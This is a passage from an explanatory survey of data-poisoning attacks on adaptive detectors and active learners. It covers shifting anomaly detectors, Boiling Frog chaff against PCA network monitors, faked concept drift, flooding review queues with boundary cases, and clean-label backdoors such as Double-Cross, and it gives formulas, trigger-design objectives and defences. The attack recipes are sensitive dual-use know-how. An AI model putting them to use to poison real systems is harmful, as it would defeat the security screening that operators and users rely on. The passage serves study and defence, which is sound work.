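With $n=1{,}000$ and a target two radii outside the sphere, the attacker needs about 6,389 points if the detector keeps everything and 2,000 if it uses a fixed window. For a target five radii outside, it needs about 147,000 and 5,000, respectively.

### What forgetting costs

Kloft and Laskov do not recommend keeping every past request, because that defeats the purpose of an adaptive detector. After a million requests, the centre moves only about a millionth of the way towards each new one, whether an attacker or an ordinary user sent it.

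The same formulas show how much a defender slows adaptation by keeping all past data. Suppose honest traffic moves permanently to a new average, close enough to the old one that the detector still accepts it. Starting from 1,000 points, a detector that keeps everything needs 9,000 new requests to cover 90% of the distance, and one with a fixed window needs about 2,300. Keeping everything therefore makes adaptation to honest traffic about four times as slow here, while the two-radius attack requires about three times as many requests.

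The tradeoff favors full memory more when the attacker's target is distant, because the number of points the attacker needs grows exponentially with distance. To reach an exploit 0.18 radii outside the sphere, the attacker would need 198 points against full memory and 180 against a fixed window. The exploits that Kloft and Laskov tested on real web traffic were at most about that far outside, so the exponential growth would have made little difference.

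Doubling the window size $n$ doubles the effort an attack takes, but it also doubles the time the detector takes to follow an honest change in traffic, so changing the window size alone cannot hinder the attacker without slowing the detector equally.

The $i/n$ result applies directly to a detector that discards a small share of its current average each time a point arrives. Discarding a random old point gives the same result on average, and discarding the oldest is about as weak, because the attacker knows in advance which point will be discarded. Kloft and Laskov hoped that discarding the stored point nearest to the new one would work better, because it should keep the data varied. The attacker can choose a new point as far as possible from the stored point it will replace, provided that stored point is still the nearest. In simulations with 100 stored points, the attacker's progress was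 again linear. When each point had many measurements, the attack progressed even faster than it did against the simpler rule.

### When most of the traffic is honest

An attacker rarely sends all of a detector's traffic. Suppose each new point comes from the attacker with probability $v$, and the rest are honest points whose average is the original centre. The honest points pull the centre back, and they pull harder the further it has moved. On average,

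$$\mathbb E[D_{i+1}]=\mathbb E[D_i]+\frac{1}{n}\Big(v-(1-v)\,\mathbb E[D_i]\Big).$$

The forward and backward pulls balance when the displacement is

$$\frac{v}{1-v},$$

and the average displacement never exceeds this, however long the attack goes on. With 10% of the traffic, the attacker can move the centre by 0.11 radii. With half the traffic the limit is one radius, and with two thirds it is two. An attacker who wants a displacement of two radii and has less than two thirds of the traffic should therefore expect to fail. (Kloft and Laskov's comment on this result prints the inequality backwards. An attack fails when the displacement it needs is greater than the limit.)

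This limit is a much stronger guarantee than the exponential attack effort, and it applies to a detector that discards old data. But it holds only if honest points are independent draws from a fixed distribution, all lie within the original sphere, and are all still accepted after the sphere has moved. The limit is on the average displacement, although the spread around that average vanishes for large windows and long attacks.

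The assumption of an unchanging distribution is awkward, because changing traffic is the reason for having a window. If honest traffic drifts towards the exploit, the limit moves with it. The limit also holds only if the attacker's share stays below $v$ throughout. With a window of 1,000 requests, someone who sends 5% of a website's daily traffic could send most of what arrives in a quiet hour before dawn, which might be enough to push their share of the window above $v$.

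### Halting when false alarms rise

As the sphere moves, some legitimate points on the far side fall outside it. The detector flags them and no longer trains on them, so the attacker's share of the training data rises and the sphere moves faster.

Kloft and Laskov use those false alarms as a warning. The operator tracks the share of honest traffic that the detector rejects and, if it exceeds a limit $f$, restores a safe earlier version of the model. If honest traffic is also spread symmetrically along the direction of the attack, the average displacement is at most

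$$\frac{v+f(1-v)}{(1-v)(1-f)}.$$

When $f=0$, this reduces to the earlier limit. For an attacker with 5% of the traffic, raising $f$ from zero to 1% raises the limit only from 0.053 to 0.063 radii, so the operator can tolerate a few false alarms without letting the attacker shift the detector much further.

This rule requires the operator to know which alarms are false. The paper's experiments measured the false-alarm rate on a reserved set of honest requests, which in practice would go out of date as traffic changed. A real change in traffic also causes false alarms, so the rule may halt learning just when the detector needs to adapt. An attacker content with an outdated detector could trigger the halt on purpose.

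### Tests on real web traffic

Kloft and Laskov (2010) tested these limits in an earlier version of the paper, using requests to a web server at the research institute Fraunhofer FIRST. They took 20 exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing computer defences, and trained the detector on 1,000 honest requests at a time. They set the radius so that the detector would flag 0.1% of honest traffic.

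The exploits lay very close to normal traffic, between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the sphere. According to the formula, an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to get them accepted. In a simulated attack using the most distant exploit, which had a predicted share of 15.2%, the attacker failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

When the attacker sent all the traffic to a detector that stored 250 requests and used the nearest-point rule, every exploit got through after the attacker had sent at most 35% as many requests as the detector stored.

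Not every combination of byte counts corresponds to a possible request, so the researchers built the attack requests by joining pieces of ordinary requests in roughly the right proportions. They suggest hiding the joined pieces in the body of a GET request, which web servers are supposed to ignore. The requests end up very long, which an operator might notice.

The protection a 5–15% requirement offers depends on how much traffic the site gets. Kloft and Laskov point out that supplying that share of a very busy site's traffic could cost an attacker more than the break-in is worth. But at a site with 1,000 honest requests a day, the attacker would need to add only about 60 to 180.

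### Slow poisoning of a whole network

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector that watches an internet provider's entire backbone for floods of traffic meant to knock a victim offline. Nelson gives a fuller account in his dissertation. The provider can easily measure the total volume on each link, but not the separate city-to-city flows that make it up. Volumes on different links tend to rise and fall together, so a few patterns describe most of the variation. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique, finds those patterns by looking for the directions in which the measurements vary most. On Abilene, a US backbone with 12 hubs and 144 flows, four patterns captured most of the variation.

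The detector subtracts whatever these patterns can explain from each measurement $x$ and raises an alarm if too much is left over:

$$\big\lVert P\,(x-\hat c)\big\rVert^2>Q.$$

Here $\hat c$ is the average measurement, $P$ removes the normal patterns, and $Q$ is the threshold.

An attacker who plans to flood one flow first sends harmless extra traffic, called chaff, along it. The attacker varies the amount of chaff so that the flow's volume rises and falls widely. Because the detector uses PCA to model the largest variations in traffic as normal, its model begins to include these changes. When the flood arrives, the detector subtracts much of it as normal traffic.

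Before any poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of simulated floods. An attacker who could see only the traffic entering at their own link added more chaff whenever that traffic was already heavy. When this raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, the detector missed 28% of floods. A hypothetical attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, could make it miss 38% with the same amount of chaff. At a 20% increase, even the attacker with the local view made the detector little better than guessing.

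A sudden 20% rise in traffic might attract attention, so the researchers also tried increasing the chaff gradually, which they call a Boiling Frog attack. The provider retrained the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing anything the detector had flagged. When the chaff increased average traffic on the attacked links by 5% a week, the detector missed half of all floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%. The filter removed only about 5% of the chaff on the slower schedules.

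The multi-week tests used simulated traffic with no underlying change from week to week. The real Abilene traffic varied so much that the PCA detector often performed badly without any attack. Nelson argues that steady traffic is the best case for the detector, so an attack that succeeds there suggests it would also succeed in practice. That seems reasonable, but the detector's poor performance on real traffic also raises doubts about how useful it was.

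### Using medians to resist poisoning

Rubinstein and colleagues' defence, also called ANTIDOTE, changes how the detector measures variation. PCA uses variance, which squares each measurement's distance from the average, so a few extreme values can dominate it. ANTIDOTE uses the *median absolute deviation*, the median distance from the median:

$$\operatorname{MAD}=\operatorname{median}_i\,\big|\,r_i-\operatorname{median}_j r_j\,\big|.$$

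For the values 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the standard deviation is about 1.6 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 1. If 12 becomes 100, the standard deviation rises to about 40 and the MAD stays at 1. An attacker has to control half the data to move the MAD by an arbitrary amount.

No simple formula gives the directions with the largest MAD, so ANTIDOTE searches for them over a grid of angles. It sets its alarm threshold from the median and MAD of the leftover traffic, using a distribution in which large values are more common than in a normal distribution. This distribution matched the data better.

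At any level of chaff, an attacker evaded ANTIDOTE about half as often as the original detector. ANTIDOTE was very slightly worse without poisoning, but better with just 5% chaff. In the slow attack, when the chaff added 2% a week, attackers evaded ANTIDOTE less than 20% of the time after ten weeks, compared with more than 50% for the original. Faster schedules worked for a few weeks and then became less effective, because ANTIDOTE began to reject the chaff.

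Part of this advantage may come from the choice of attacks. The attacker with full knowledge designed chaff to fool PCA, and that chaff became the least effective kind against ANTIDOTE. An attacker who designed chaff for ANTIDOTE would presumably do better.

Robust statistics can also slow a detector's adaptation to real changes in honest traffic. A median largely ignores a change that affects a minority of the data, and a real change may affect only a minority at first. The simulations held honest traffic steady over many weeks, so they couldn't measure this delay.

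### Faking a change, or hiding one

Some systems retrain only when a drift detector signals that the stream has changed, then replace the old classifier with one trained on recent cases. Most of these detectors check for a rise in the classifier's errors or a shift in some other statistic. Security teams also use drift detectors to rank individual files for analysts, but here the detector determines when to replace the whole model.

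Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, describe two ways to exploit this adaptation. An attacker can fake a change in the data while the stream is stable, so that the system discards a good classifier and learns from the attacker's data. Or the attacker can wait for a real change and send cases that contradict it, so that the system adapts slowly or not at all.

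In their taxonomy, the attacker can poison either single instances or whole concepts. Single poisoned instances are scattered through the stream, with wrong labels or altered features. They are unlikely to cause a false drift signal, but they can interfere with adaptation to a real change. A poisoned concept is a group of cases that fit together, as a real new population of users or files would. It can trigger a false drift signal or block a real one, and filters that look for isolated outliers will miss it.

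When people label only part of the stream, fake drift also uses up the labelling budget, because the false cases look new. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that even if the expert recognises every one as an attack, the time and money have already been spent.

If an attacker sends the same cases that a real change would bring, no test on those cases alone can tell the fake change from the real one. Korycki and Krawczyk therefore assume that a real change becomes more and more visible as the stream continues, while attacks come in bursts and make up a small part of the stream. Someone who attacks a little more each week, as in Boiling Frog, would violate that assumption.

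Their own drift detector is a small neural network, called a restricted Boltzmann machine, that learns to compress and reconstruct each case together with its label. If recent cases resemble earlier ones, the reconstruction is accurate. The detector averages the reconstruction error over batches of 25 to 100 cases, follows the trend, and tests statistically whether the trend in one batch helps predict the trend in the next. If it doesn't, the detector signals a change.

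Two modifications are meant to keep poisoned cases from corrupting the detector itself. One limits how much extreme cases can influence each training step. The other adds a model of noise and switches off inputs that seem to fit it. When the researchers tested each one separately, the first helped more against single instances and the second more against whole concepts.

### How well the robust detector worked

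Korycki and Krawczyk compared their detector with five others on 12 streams, six synthetic and six real, each with one million to ten million cases. To poison single instances, they gave 5% to 25% of the cases a randomly chosen wrong label. To poison concepts, they inserted 10 to 100 artificial groups of 250 cases each. With enough of these groups, every system that used one of the older detectors did worse than random guessing, even though 100 groups contain only 25,000 cases, at most 2.5% of any stream.

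To measure robustness, they define the relative loss at poisoning level $l$ as

$$\mathrm{RLR}_l=\frac{M_0-M_l}{M_0},$$

where $M_0$ is the system's performance on the clean stream and $M_l$ its performance on the poisoned one. A fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% gives 0.25, so a lower number should be better. The published results, however, rank higher numbers as better. The formula for combining several levels is also inconsistent with them, because with five levels it could never give more than 0.2, and most of the published scores are well above that. The scores are therefore useful mainly for ranking the detectors.

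| Type of poisoning | Labels available | Robust detector, mean score | Best older detector, mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single instances | All | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Single instances | 5–30% | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Whole concepts | All | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Whole concepts | 5–30% | 0.66 | 0.34 |

These scores are averages over the 12 streams, and higher is better, as in the published rankings. The new detector ranked first on every stream in all four settings. Its lead over the best older detector grew slightly when labels were scarce and was largest against whole concepts.

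The experiments provide less evidence about attackers who cannot control labels. Random wrong labels are closer to ordinary noise than to the carefully designed attacks in the paper's taxonomy, and a careful reviewer would have corrected them. In the tests with few labels, the researchers also chose at random which cases to label, so an attacker could not draw reviewers towards particular cases. The warning about wasted labelling budgets therefore remains untested.

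### Learners that keep no old examples

Forgetting is also a problem in *continual learning*, where a model learns tasks one after another and has to remember the earlier ones. Some of these systems are "exemplar-free", meaning they store no examples from past tasks. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker who can tamper with the data for only one task, knows nothing about the model and cannot see the tasks before or after.

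Standard image corruptions were enough to seriously harm the model. It became worse at the tasks it had already learned and less able to learn new ones, so training on clean data may do less to help a poisoned model recover. In the centroid detector, by contrast, legitimate traffic gradually pulls the centre back once the attack stops, as long as the detector still accepts that traffic.

Pawlak and colleagues propose checking each task for poison using task vectors, which record how training on a task changed the model's weights. A defender can do this without keeping any old examples.

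## Filling the review queue with cases near the decision boundary

The attackers who targeted spam filters and traffic detectors did not have to compete for a reviewer's time. Where people can label only a few cases, an attacker's case has no effect until the selection rule picks it. Uncertainty sampling makes this easier to arrange because it always picks the case the model is least sure about, so anyone who can make a case that leaves the model completely unsure can get it labeled next.

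Operators still have good reason to use the rule. Deng and Elezi (2024), in *Deep Active Learning*, compared modern alternatives and found that none based on a single model decisively beat selection by entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, and that some did worse than random selection.

### Taking the next slot

A linear classifier scores a case as $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$. The sign of the score gives the class, and $|f(x)|/\lVert w\rVert$ is the distance to the decision boundary. An attacker who knows $w$ and $b$ can take any ordinary case and slide it straight onto the boundary:

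$$x'=x-\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

The new case scores exactly zero, so it outranks every genuine case that is not on the boundary. If reviewers handle ten cases a day, an attacker can take up all of their time with ten such cases.

The attacker can often get close enough to the boundary without knowing $w$ or $b$. Suppose the cases form two clouds in the plane, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, with centres four units apart. The model's boundary runs roughly halfway between them, but the attacker doesn't know exactly where. Among 190 honest cases, the one nearest the boundary is typically about 0.05 units away. The attacker submits a point from the middle of each cloud, gets two different verdicts, submits the point halfway between, and keeps halving the gap in which the verdict changes. After seven halvings the gap is $4/2^7\approx 0.03$ units wide, and a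 case from the middle of it will usually be first in the queue. The search runs along a single line, so it takes hardly any longer with a thousand features than with two.

This works only if the attacker can see the model's decisions and can build cases near the decision boundary. Building them is easy with photographs, which can be blended, but harder with programs, because half of one joined to half of another probably won't run.

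Mapping the whole boundary takes more effort. *Active Deep Learning Attacks under Strict Rate Limitations for Online API Calls* (2018) considers attackers who can send an online classifier only a limited number of queries and use active learning themselves to make the most of them. In their 2017 study, David Miller and colleagues mention a technique that can copy a commercial classifier with perhaps ten thousand queries or more. They point out that its random queries look nothing like a customer's, so the service could easily spot them.

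### A proposal from 2014

*Sampling Attack against Active Learning in Adversarial Environment* (2012) showed that adding or deleting cases could make a naive Bayes learner use its labels less efficiently. In *Adversarial Active Learning* (2014), Brad Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues described the problem more fully. They argued that security needs active learning more than most fields do, but that active learning also introduces new weaknesses and makes some old ones worse. They presented their work as an open-problem paper and proposed SALT, a software testbed for further research.

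Their example used a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier, on two clouds of points like those above. In each round, the attacker added one case near the current boundary, choosing the one whose label would reduce accuracy the most. The learner sent that case for review, and the classifier's accuracy fell.

David Miller and colleagues objected to three assumptions. The first was that the attacker knew the true joint distribution of features and labels, since anyone who knew it could work out the best possible classifier without training. The second was that the attacker knew the exact boundary after every round, which in practice might take a lot of probing in a short time. The third was that the reviewer would label the attacker's cases correctly, when the reviewer might mislabel them.

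They considered the mislabelling crucial to the attack's success. Where the clouds overlap, a case $x_1$ units to the right of the best boundary belongs to the right-hand class with probability $1/(1+e^{-4x_1})$, or 73% at a quarter of a unit. A reviewer gives the learner sound information by always naming the likelier class, or by naming each class as often as it occurs there. The 2014 description didn't require the reviewer to do either, so the reviewer's errors could suit the attacker every time.

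In Brad Miller's later thesis, *Scalable Platform for Malicious Content Detection Integrating Machine Learning and Manual Review*, which used over a million malware samples collected over two and a half years, sending a small fraction of the samples to human reviewers appreciably improved detection. An attacker who filled the review queue could undo that improvement.

### The same attack with correct labels

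David Miller and colleagues repeated the experiment with a reviewer who made no mistakes. They centred the clouds at $(2,0)$ and $(-2,0)$, which makes the vertical axis the best boundary. The reviewer labelled every case according to its side of that axis. The learner, a linear SVM, started with five labelled cases from each class. It then chose cases one at a time from a pool of 190 others and retrained after each label.

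The attacker knew everything the learner knew, including the current boundary. Before each pick, the attacker projected all the available cases onto the boundary, as in the formula above, and added the one that promised to teach the learner least. The measure of this was *expected utility*. To calculate it for a candidate $x_i$, retrain the model once with each label the candidate might receive. If $p$ stands for the current model's probabilities and $p_{+i}$ for the retrained model's, then

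$$U_i=\sum_{y_i}p(y_i\mid x_i)\,\frac1N\Big[\sum_{j\in L\cup\{i\}}p_{+i}(y_j\mid x_j)+\sum_{j\in U\setminus\{i\}}\sum_{y_j}p(y_j\mid x_j)\,p_{+i}(y_j\mid x_j)\Big].$$

Here $L$ and $U$ are the labelled and unlabelled cases, and $N$ is their total number. The first sum in the brackets measures how well the retrained model fits the known labels. The second measures how closely it agrees with the current model's predictions for the unlabelled cases. The outer sum averages over the labels the candidate might get. The result is a forecast of accuracy based on the learner's own predictions, so the attacker can compute it without knowing the true distribution. But the attacker still has to know the boundary after every label, which is one of the assumptions the study criticises in the 2014 paper.

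In a single run, nine correctly labelled attack cases visibly tilted the boundary away from vertical. Averaged over 10 runs, the attack reduced accuracy for about the first 15 queries, after which the learner recovered. It recovered because each correct label shows which side of the best boundary a case lies on, so the label may rule out wrong boundaries but never the best one. Once the current boundary is close to the best one, further attack cases may help refine it. David Miller and colleagues expected mislabelling to let the damage continue.

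The attack delayed learning much longer on images, where the task was to tell handwritten 5s from 6s in pictures of 784 pixels. The experiment used the same numbers of labelled and unlabelled cases as before, and a test set of 918 images. A likely reason for the longer delay is that a few labels nearly fix a line in the plane, which has only two adjustable quantities (its slope and position), while a flat boundary among 784 pixel values has 784.

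Another SVM, trained on the entire collection, labelled these images in place of a human reviewer. It gave every real image its true label, but it also had to label the attacker's images, some of which looked like a 5 and a 6 superimposed. A person might well have answered "neither". David Miller and colleagues argue that reviewers can reject cases they cannot confidently classify. Rejection would keep the image out of the training data, but the attacker would still have used up a review.

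More recent work has extended the attack to deep networks. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) planted backdoors by taking cases near the boundary and tuning them to make the model even less certain about them. The backdoors worked up to 94% of the time.

### Mixing two selection rules

The 2017 study's defence is to randomise how the learner selects cases for review. With probability $p$ the learner picks the case with the highest expected utility, and otherwise it picks the most uncertain case (uncertainty sampling). The selection rules compared as follows on the digits.

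| Selection rule | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling ($p=0$) | Best | Worst, because every label goes to an attack case |
| Mixed ($p$ from 0.25 to 0.75) | Similar results for every $p$ | Better as $p$ rises, with a fast and steady fall in error at 0.75 |
| Expected utility ($p=1$) | Fastest early progress, but a worse boundary in the end | Fastest early progress, but a worse boundary in the end |
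| Random | Poor | Good |

The mixture helps because the attacker selects cases for their low expected utility, so a rule that favors high expected utility will hardly ever pick them. On average, a share $p$ of the labels goes to honest cases. Out of 20 queries, about 15 labels go to honest cases at $p=0.75$, five at $p=0.25$, and none with pure uncertainty sampling.

Used alone, expected utility drew many of its cases from one class on the clouds of points, which biased the learner whether or not anyone was attacking. Uncertainty sampling is also good at finding classes that nobody has labelled yet, which in security may be new kinds of attack. Both are reasons to combine the two rules.

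The evidence for the mixed rule is fairly thin. It comes from 10 runs of a linear model on two small, two-class problems, with one case reviewed at a time, and the attacker never adapted to the defence. Expected utility is just as predictable as uncertainty, and this attacker already knows how to calculate it. The attacker could add two cases per round, one on the boundary and one with high expected utility, and perhaps fill every review slot. The second case might teach the learner something useful, which would make the attack less damaging. But expected utility depends on the model's current guesses, which are poor early in training.

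Random picks are harder to exploit. Suppose the learner picks at random with probability $p$ and otherwise by uncertainty, and the attacker supplies a share $\alpha$ of the pool. If an attack case always tops the uncertainty ranking, the attacker's average share of the reviews is

$$(1-p)+p\,\alpha.$$

With $p=0.75$ and a single attack case among 190 honest ones, the attacker's share of all picks is only slightly more than a quarter. If attack cases make up half the pool, it is 62.5%. The attacker can increase their share of the random picks only by sending more cases, and this limit also makes it easier to prove guarantees for random checks.

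Choosing cases with a little randomness seems to do little harm when nobody is attacking. *Stochastic Batch Acquisition* found that drawing cases at random, favoring those with higher scores or ranks, could match batch-selection methods that need far more computation. Lu, Li and Lin, in *A More Robust Baseline for Active Learning by Injecting Randomness*, added randomness to uncertainty sampling because the plain version sometimes fails to beat random selection. These rules face a harder test under attack, because a rule that favors uncertain cases also favors cases an attacker has placed on the boundary.

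### Images that a model cannot tell apart

A correctly labelled boundary case stops being useful to the attacker once the learner has learned from it. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, Müller and Böttinger (2021) designed cases that leave the learner just as unsure no matter how many of them people label.

Teams with few labels often start with a large network that someone else has trained on other data. They freeze this network, use it to convert each image into a list of features, and train only a small classifier, called the head, on those features. If they use a popular network such as ResNet50, the attacker can download the same one. The attacker then takes an ordinary picture $x$ and searches for a slight alteration $\delta$ that moves its features to a fixed point $\mu$:

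$$\delta=\arg\min_{\delta}\;\big\lVert F(x+\delta)-\mu\big\rVert_2+\beta\lVert\delta\rVert_2.$$

$F$ is the frozen network, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the alteration smaller. The attacker alters pictures from every class this way, so that their features all become nearly the same. A reviewer still sees a bird, a horse or a dog and labels it correctly, but, as with the boxes at the refund desk, the model lacks that information. The head receives nearly identical features with ten different labels, so the best it can do is give each class a probability of 10%. That is the greatest possible uncertainty, and more labels of the same kind will not reduce it.

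The attacker needs to know the frozen network but not the head or the selection rule. Müller and Böttinger set every feature in $\mu$ to zero, partly because ordinary images rarely produce all-zero features, so the head is unsure about them from the start.

The researchers tested the attack on two image collections, STL10 and CIFAR-10, and on short sound clips from Google's AudioSet. In each test, they hid 500 altered cases in the pool, trained the head on 20 honest labels, and let it request 500 more labels, using entropy to choose the cases. The altered cases made up about 13% of the pool for STL10 and less than 2% for the other two.

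| Data | Layers in the head | Altered cases among the 500 picks | Accuracy without attack → with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 1 | 100% | 86.2% → 34.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100% | 43.2% → 26.7% |
| AudioSet | 1 | 100% | 25.2% → 14.3% |
| STL10 | 2 | 86% | 84.4% → 70.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.2% | 42.8% → 34.1% |
| AudioSet | 2 | 99.8% | 26.3% → 14.1% |

The STL10 results matter most, because the other two classifiers performed badly even without an attack. Random guessing among AudioSet's ten classes would be right about 10% of the time.

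Most of the lost accuracy probably comes from the honest labels the learner never received. A one-layer head multiplies the features by a matrix of weights and adds a constant for each class. When all the features are zero, the weights have no effect on the output, so the labels of perfectly collided images can change only the constants, and the weights depend on the 20 honest labels. The two-layer result on STL10 fits this explanation, because the learner also received 70 honest labels and did much better. Müller and Böttinger did not report how well a head performs with the first 20 labels alone, which would have tested this explanation directly.

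An attacker could prepare all 500 altered cases in less than a day on an ordinary laptop processor, since each took one to two minutes.

Unfreezing the network and training it together with the head removed the effect completely. However, this takes far more computing and many more labels, and ResNet50, with over 25 million weights, could easily overfit a small dataset. By the time a team has enough labels to try it, the attacker may already have wasted much of the labeling budget. A less demanding option might be to skip cases whose features nearly match those of cases already reviewed, since these collisions depend on almost exact matches.

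### Hard cases that occur naturally

An attacker may not need to construct examples. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tried many active learning methods on questions about images, using five models and four datasets, and none did better than random selection. They blamed "collective outliers", groups of examples that the methods tend to pick but the models fail to learn, such as questions about text in the image or questions that require outside knowledge. Active learning became more efficient as the researchers removed these examples from the pool.

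*A Survey on Deep Active Learning* (2024) describes a vicious circle that can arise when outliers impair the model's learning and the system keeps selecting them. Unfamiliar data can also cause problems. In *When Active Learning Fails* (2025), models predicted the formation energy of fluorine compounds, which were missing from their training data. Picking the most uncertain compounds did no better than random selection until the models were training on a fifth of the available new data.

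In these studies, the problem arose without an attacker. An attacker who discovered such a group of cases could send more of them, and finding out what a model is bad at may be easier than locating its decision boundary. The cases would be genuine, so a reviewer would have no reason to suspect them.

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, call an attempt to make a model less certain an underconfidence attack. In one of their examples, an attacker raises a model's uncertainty about tumour scans so that doctors spend unnecessary time on them. Their experiments cover only the opposite attack, which makes a model overconfident. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) suggests a financial motive. In systems that send each case to one of several experts, an attacker could direct extra cases to a particular expert,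 who would then earn more.

A small attack can also waste a disproportionate number of the defender's labels. *Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs* (2026) considers learners that classify the nodes of a network, such as accounts joined by links. One existing method, $S^2$, needs a number of labels proportional to the size of the border between groups. An attacker may be able to make that border grow faster than the effort they put in.

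### A defence that selects for variety

One result seems to show that active learning can protect against bad labels. In *Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks*, Lin, Luley and Xiong (2021) trained a classifier to tell airplanes from frogs with eleven simulated labellers. Ten made mistakes 5% of the time, and the eleventh deliberately labelled airplanes as frogs. With random selection, accuracy stayed between 44% and 52% even after all 3,000 images had labels. The paper's active learning method reached 89% with about a third of the images labelled.

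The selection rule may not account for much of the method's success. The method also tests the model on a secured set of trusted images after each update. If accuracy falls too far, three independent labellers check the latest batch, and the system discards any image on which they disagree. It also generates extra training images from those already labelled. The experiment did not test these parts separately. The collapse under random selection is also surprising, because the malicious labeller would have seen only about one airplane in eleven if the labellers shared the work equally.

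Lin and colleagues also tested poisoned images designed to make the classifier misjudge one particular picture. Their method and random selection gave similar overall accuracy, but overall accuracy is a poor measure of protection against this kind of attack, which is meant to leave it unchanged.

They consider uncertainty sampling more vulnerable to poisoning than random selection, and do not defend it. Their own rule sorts the unlabelled images into clusters and picks the images in each cluster that are farthest from anything already labelled. It should therefore stop picking Müller and Böttinger's collided images after the first batch or so. But it favours unusual images, and an attacker can supply plenty of those.

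The method's clearest benefit was that it needed fewer labels. When the only errors were honest ones, it took an average of 572 labels to reach 89% accuracy, compared with 1,186 for random selection. With 1,186 labels, an operator could have two people label every image the method picked.

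## Planting a hidden trigger through annotators who label correctly

An attacker who crowds a review queue makes the model perform worse, and the operator may notice. A backdoor is harder to notice because it has no effect until its trigger appears. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding the trigger to training examples and changing their labels, but an outsider can't change the labels when careful people supply them. *Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021) showed how an outsider could still plant one by getting an active learner to request correct labels for the attacker's images.

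One example is a classifier that screens advertisements. The attacker uploads harmless ads that contain a faint pattern. The classifier's confidence on these ads is low, so it sends them to annotators, who correctly mark them acceptable. After retraining, the classifier treats the pattern as a sign of an acceptable ad, and the attacker adds it to racist ads to get them approved.

### Three conditions at once

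The selection rule has to pick the attacker's cases, the annotators have to see nothing odd, and the model has to learn the trigger.

Correct labels make the trigger harder for a model to learn. If someone adds the trigger to a picture of a dog and labels it "cat", only the trigger explains the label, but if the label is "dog", the model can rely on the dog and ignore the trigger. *DRL-CLBA* (2026), a study of speech classifiers, calls this a significant challenge for attacks that don't change labels.

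The uncertainty that gets a case selected also helps with learning. Take a logistic regression model in which the trigger is a feature equal to 1 when present and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be the probability the model gives to the case's correct class, which is also the class the attacker is targeting. One training step of size $\eta$ raises the trigger's weight by

$$\Delta w=\eta\,(1-p).$$

The weight rises by $0.01\eta$ if the model is already 99% sure of the right answer, and by $0.5\eta$, fifty times as much, if it is 50% sure. Deep networks are more complicated, but the gradient of their usual training loss contains the same factor, $1-p$. An attacker therefore has two reasons to prefer cases that leave the model unsure.

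A stronger pattern confuses the model more and is easier to learn, but annotators can also see it more easily, which limits how strong the attacker can make it.

### How Double-Cross balances them

The attacker in *Double-Cross Attacks* can query the model and submit unlabelled images, but does not know the model's design or weights. In the grey-box version, the attacker knows the rule that selects images for labelling, and each query returns the model's confidence in every class. In the black-box version, the attacker does not know the rule, and each query returns only the predicted class.

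The model under attack uses a form of uncertainty sampling based on the margin, the gap between its two highest class probabilities. It requests a label for an image $x$ whenever

$$p_{(1)}(x)-p_{(2)}(x)<h.$$

Most of the experiments used $h=0.3$. If the model assigns an image a 50% probability of showing a Rottweiler and a 35% probability of showing a Dobermann, the margin is 0.15, so the image goes to an annotator. The rule doesn't cap the number of images, which makes the attack easier than it would be against a fixed daily quota, because the attacker's images only have to be uncertain enough and don't have to outrank everyone else's.

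To design the trigger, the attacker trains a neural network using an objective with two penalties. The first penalizes triggers that are visible or so weak that they almost vanish. The second penalizes triggered images with a wide margin. The black-box attacker cannot see margins, so it instead penalizes images the model classifies correctly, assuming that a model is probably unsure about images it gets wrong.

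Neither penalty measures how well the model will learn the trigger. For that, the attacker relies on repeating the same trigger across many images of the target class. When using the backdoor later, the attacker can raise the success rate by making the trigger several times brighter than the version the annotators saw.

### Results on three image collections

In tests on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the model gave triggered images the attacker's label over 90% of the time and lost no accuracy on normal images. The attack images made up less than 0.1% of the training data.

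Measuring the attack as a percentage of the whole dataset makes it look smaller than it was. In one case, the attacker used 778 of 1.2 million images, which is about 0.06% of the dataset but equal to about 60% of an average ImageNet class (about 1,280 images). Anyone looking through the target class's training images would have seen triggers constantly.

The attack was less successful on smaller pictures. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested the black-box version on CIFAR-10, which has pictures of animals and vehicles, and on SVHN, which has street photographs of house numbers. After 50 rounds of retraining, it succeeded 68% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 48% on SVHN, averaged over ten target classes. The triggered images in each round were about 0.6% of the target class on CIFAR-10 and 3.9% on SVHN. The researchers also found it harder to make faint triggers for low-resolution pictures.

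Repeated retraining gives the attacker more chances. In one ImageNet test, 256 triggered images in each of two rounds worked better than 512 in a single round. Fainter triggers also reached high success rates if the attacker sent them over more rounds.

The attack needs up to about 520,000 queries to train the network that makes the trigger. Stopping this training early made the trigger easier to see, but not necessarily harder for the model to learn. An operator could therefore make the attack much more difficult by limiting queries per customer.

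### A test with paid annotators

In June 2020, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tried the selection and labelling steps on Amazon SageMaker, a commercial service that can pick uncertain images and send them to paid online workers. They attacked only their own model. They submitted two sets of 500 images, showing recreational vehicles, Rottweilers, crayfish, hummingbirds and great grey owls. Of the 1,000 images, 210 had triggers. Three workers labelled each image as one of the five classes or "unsure".

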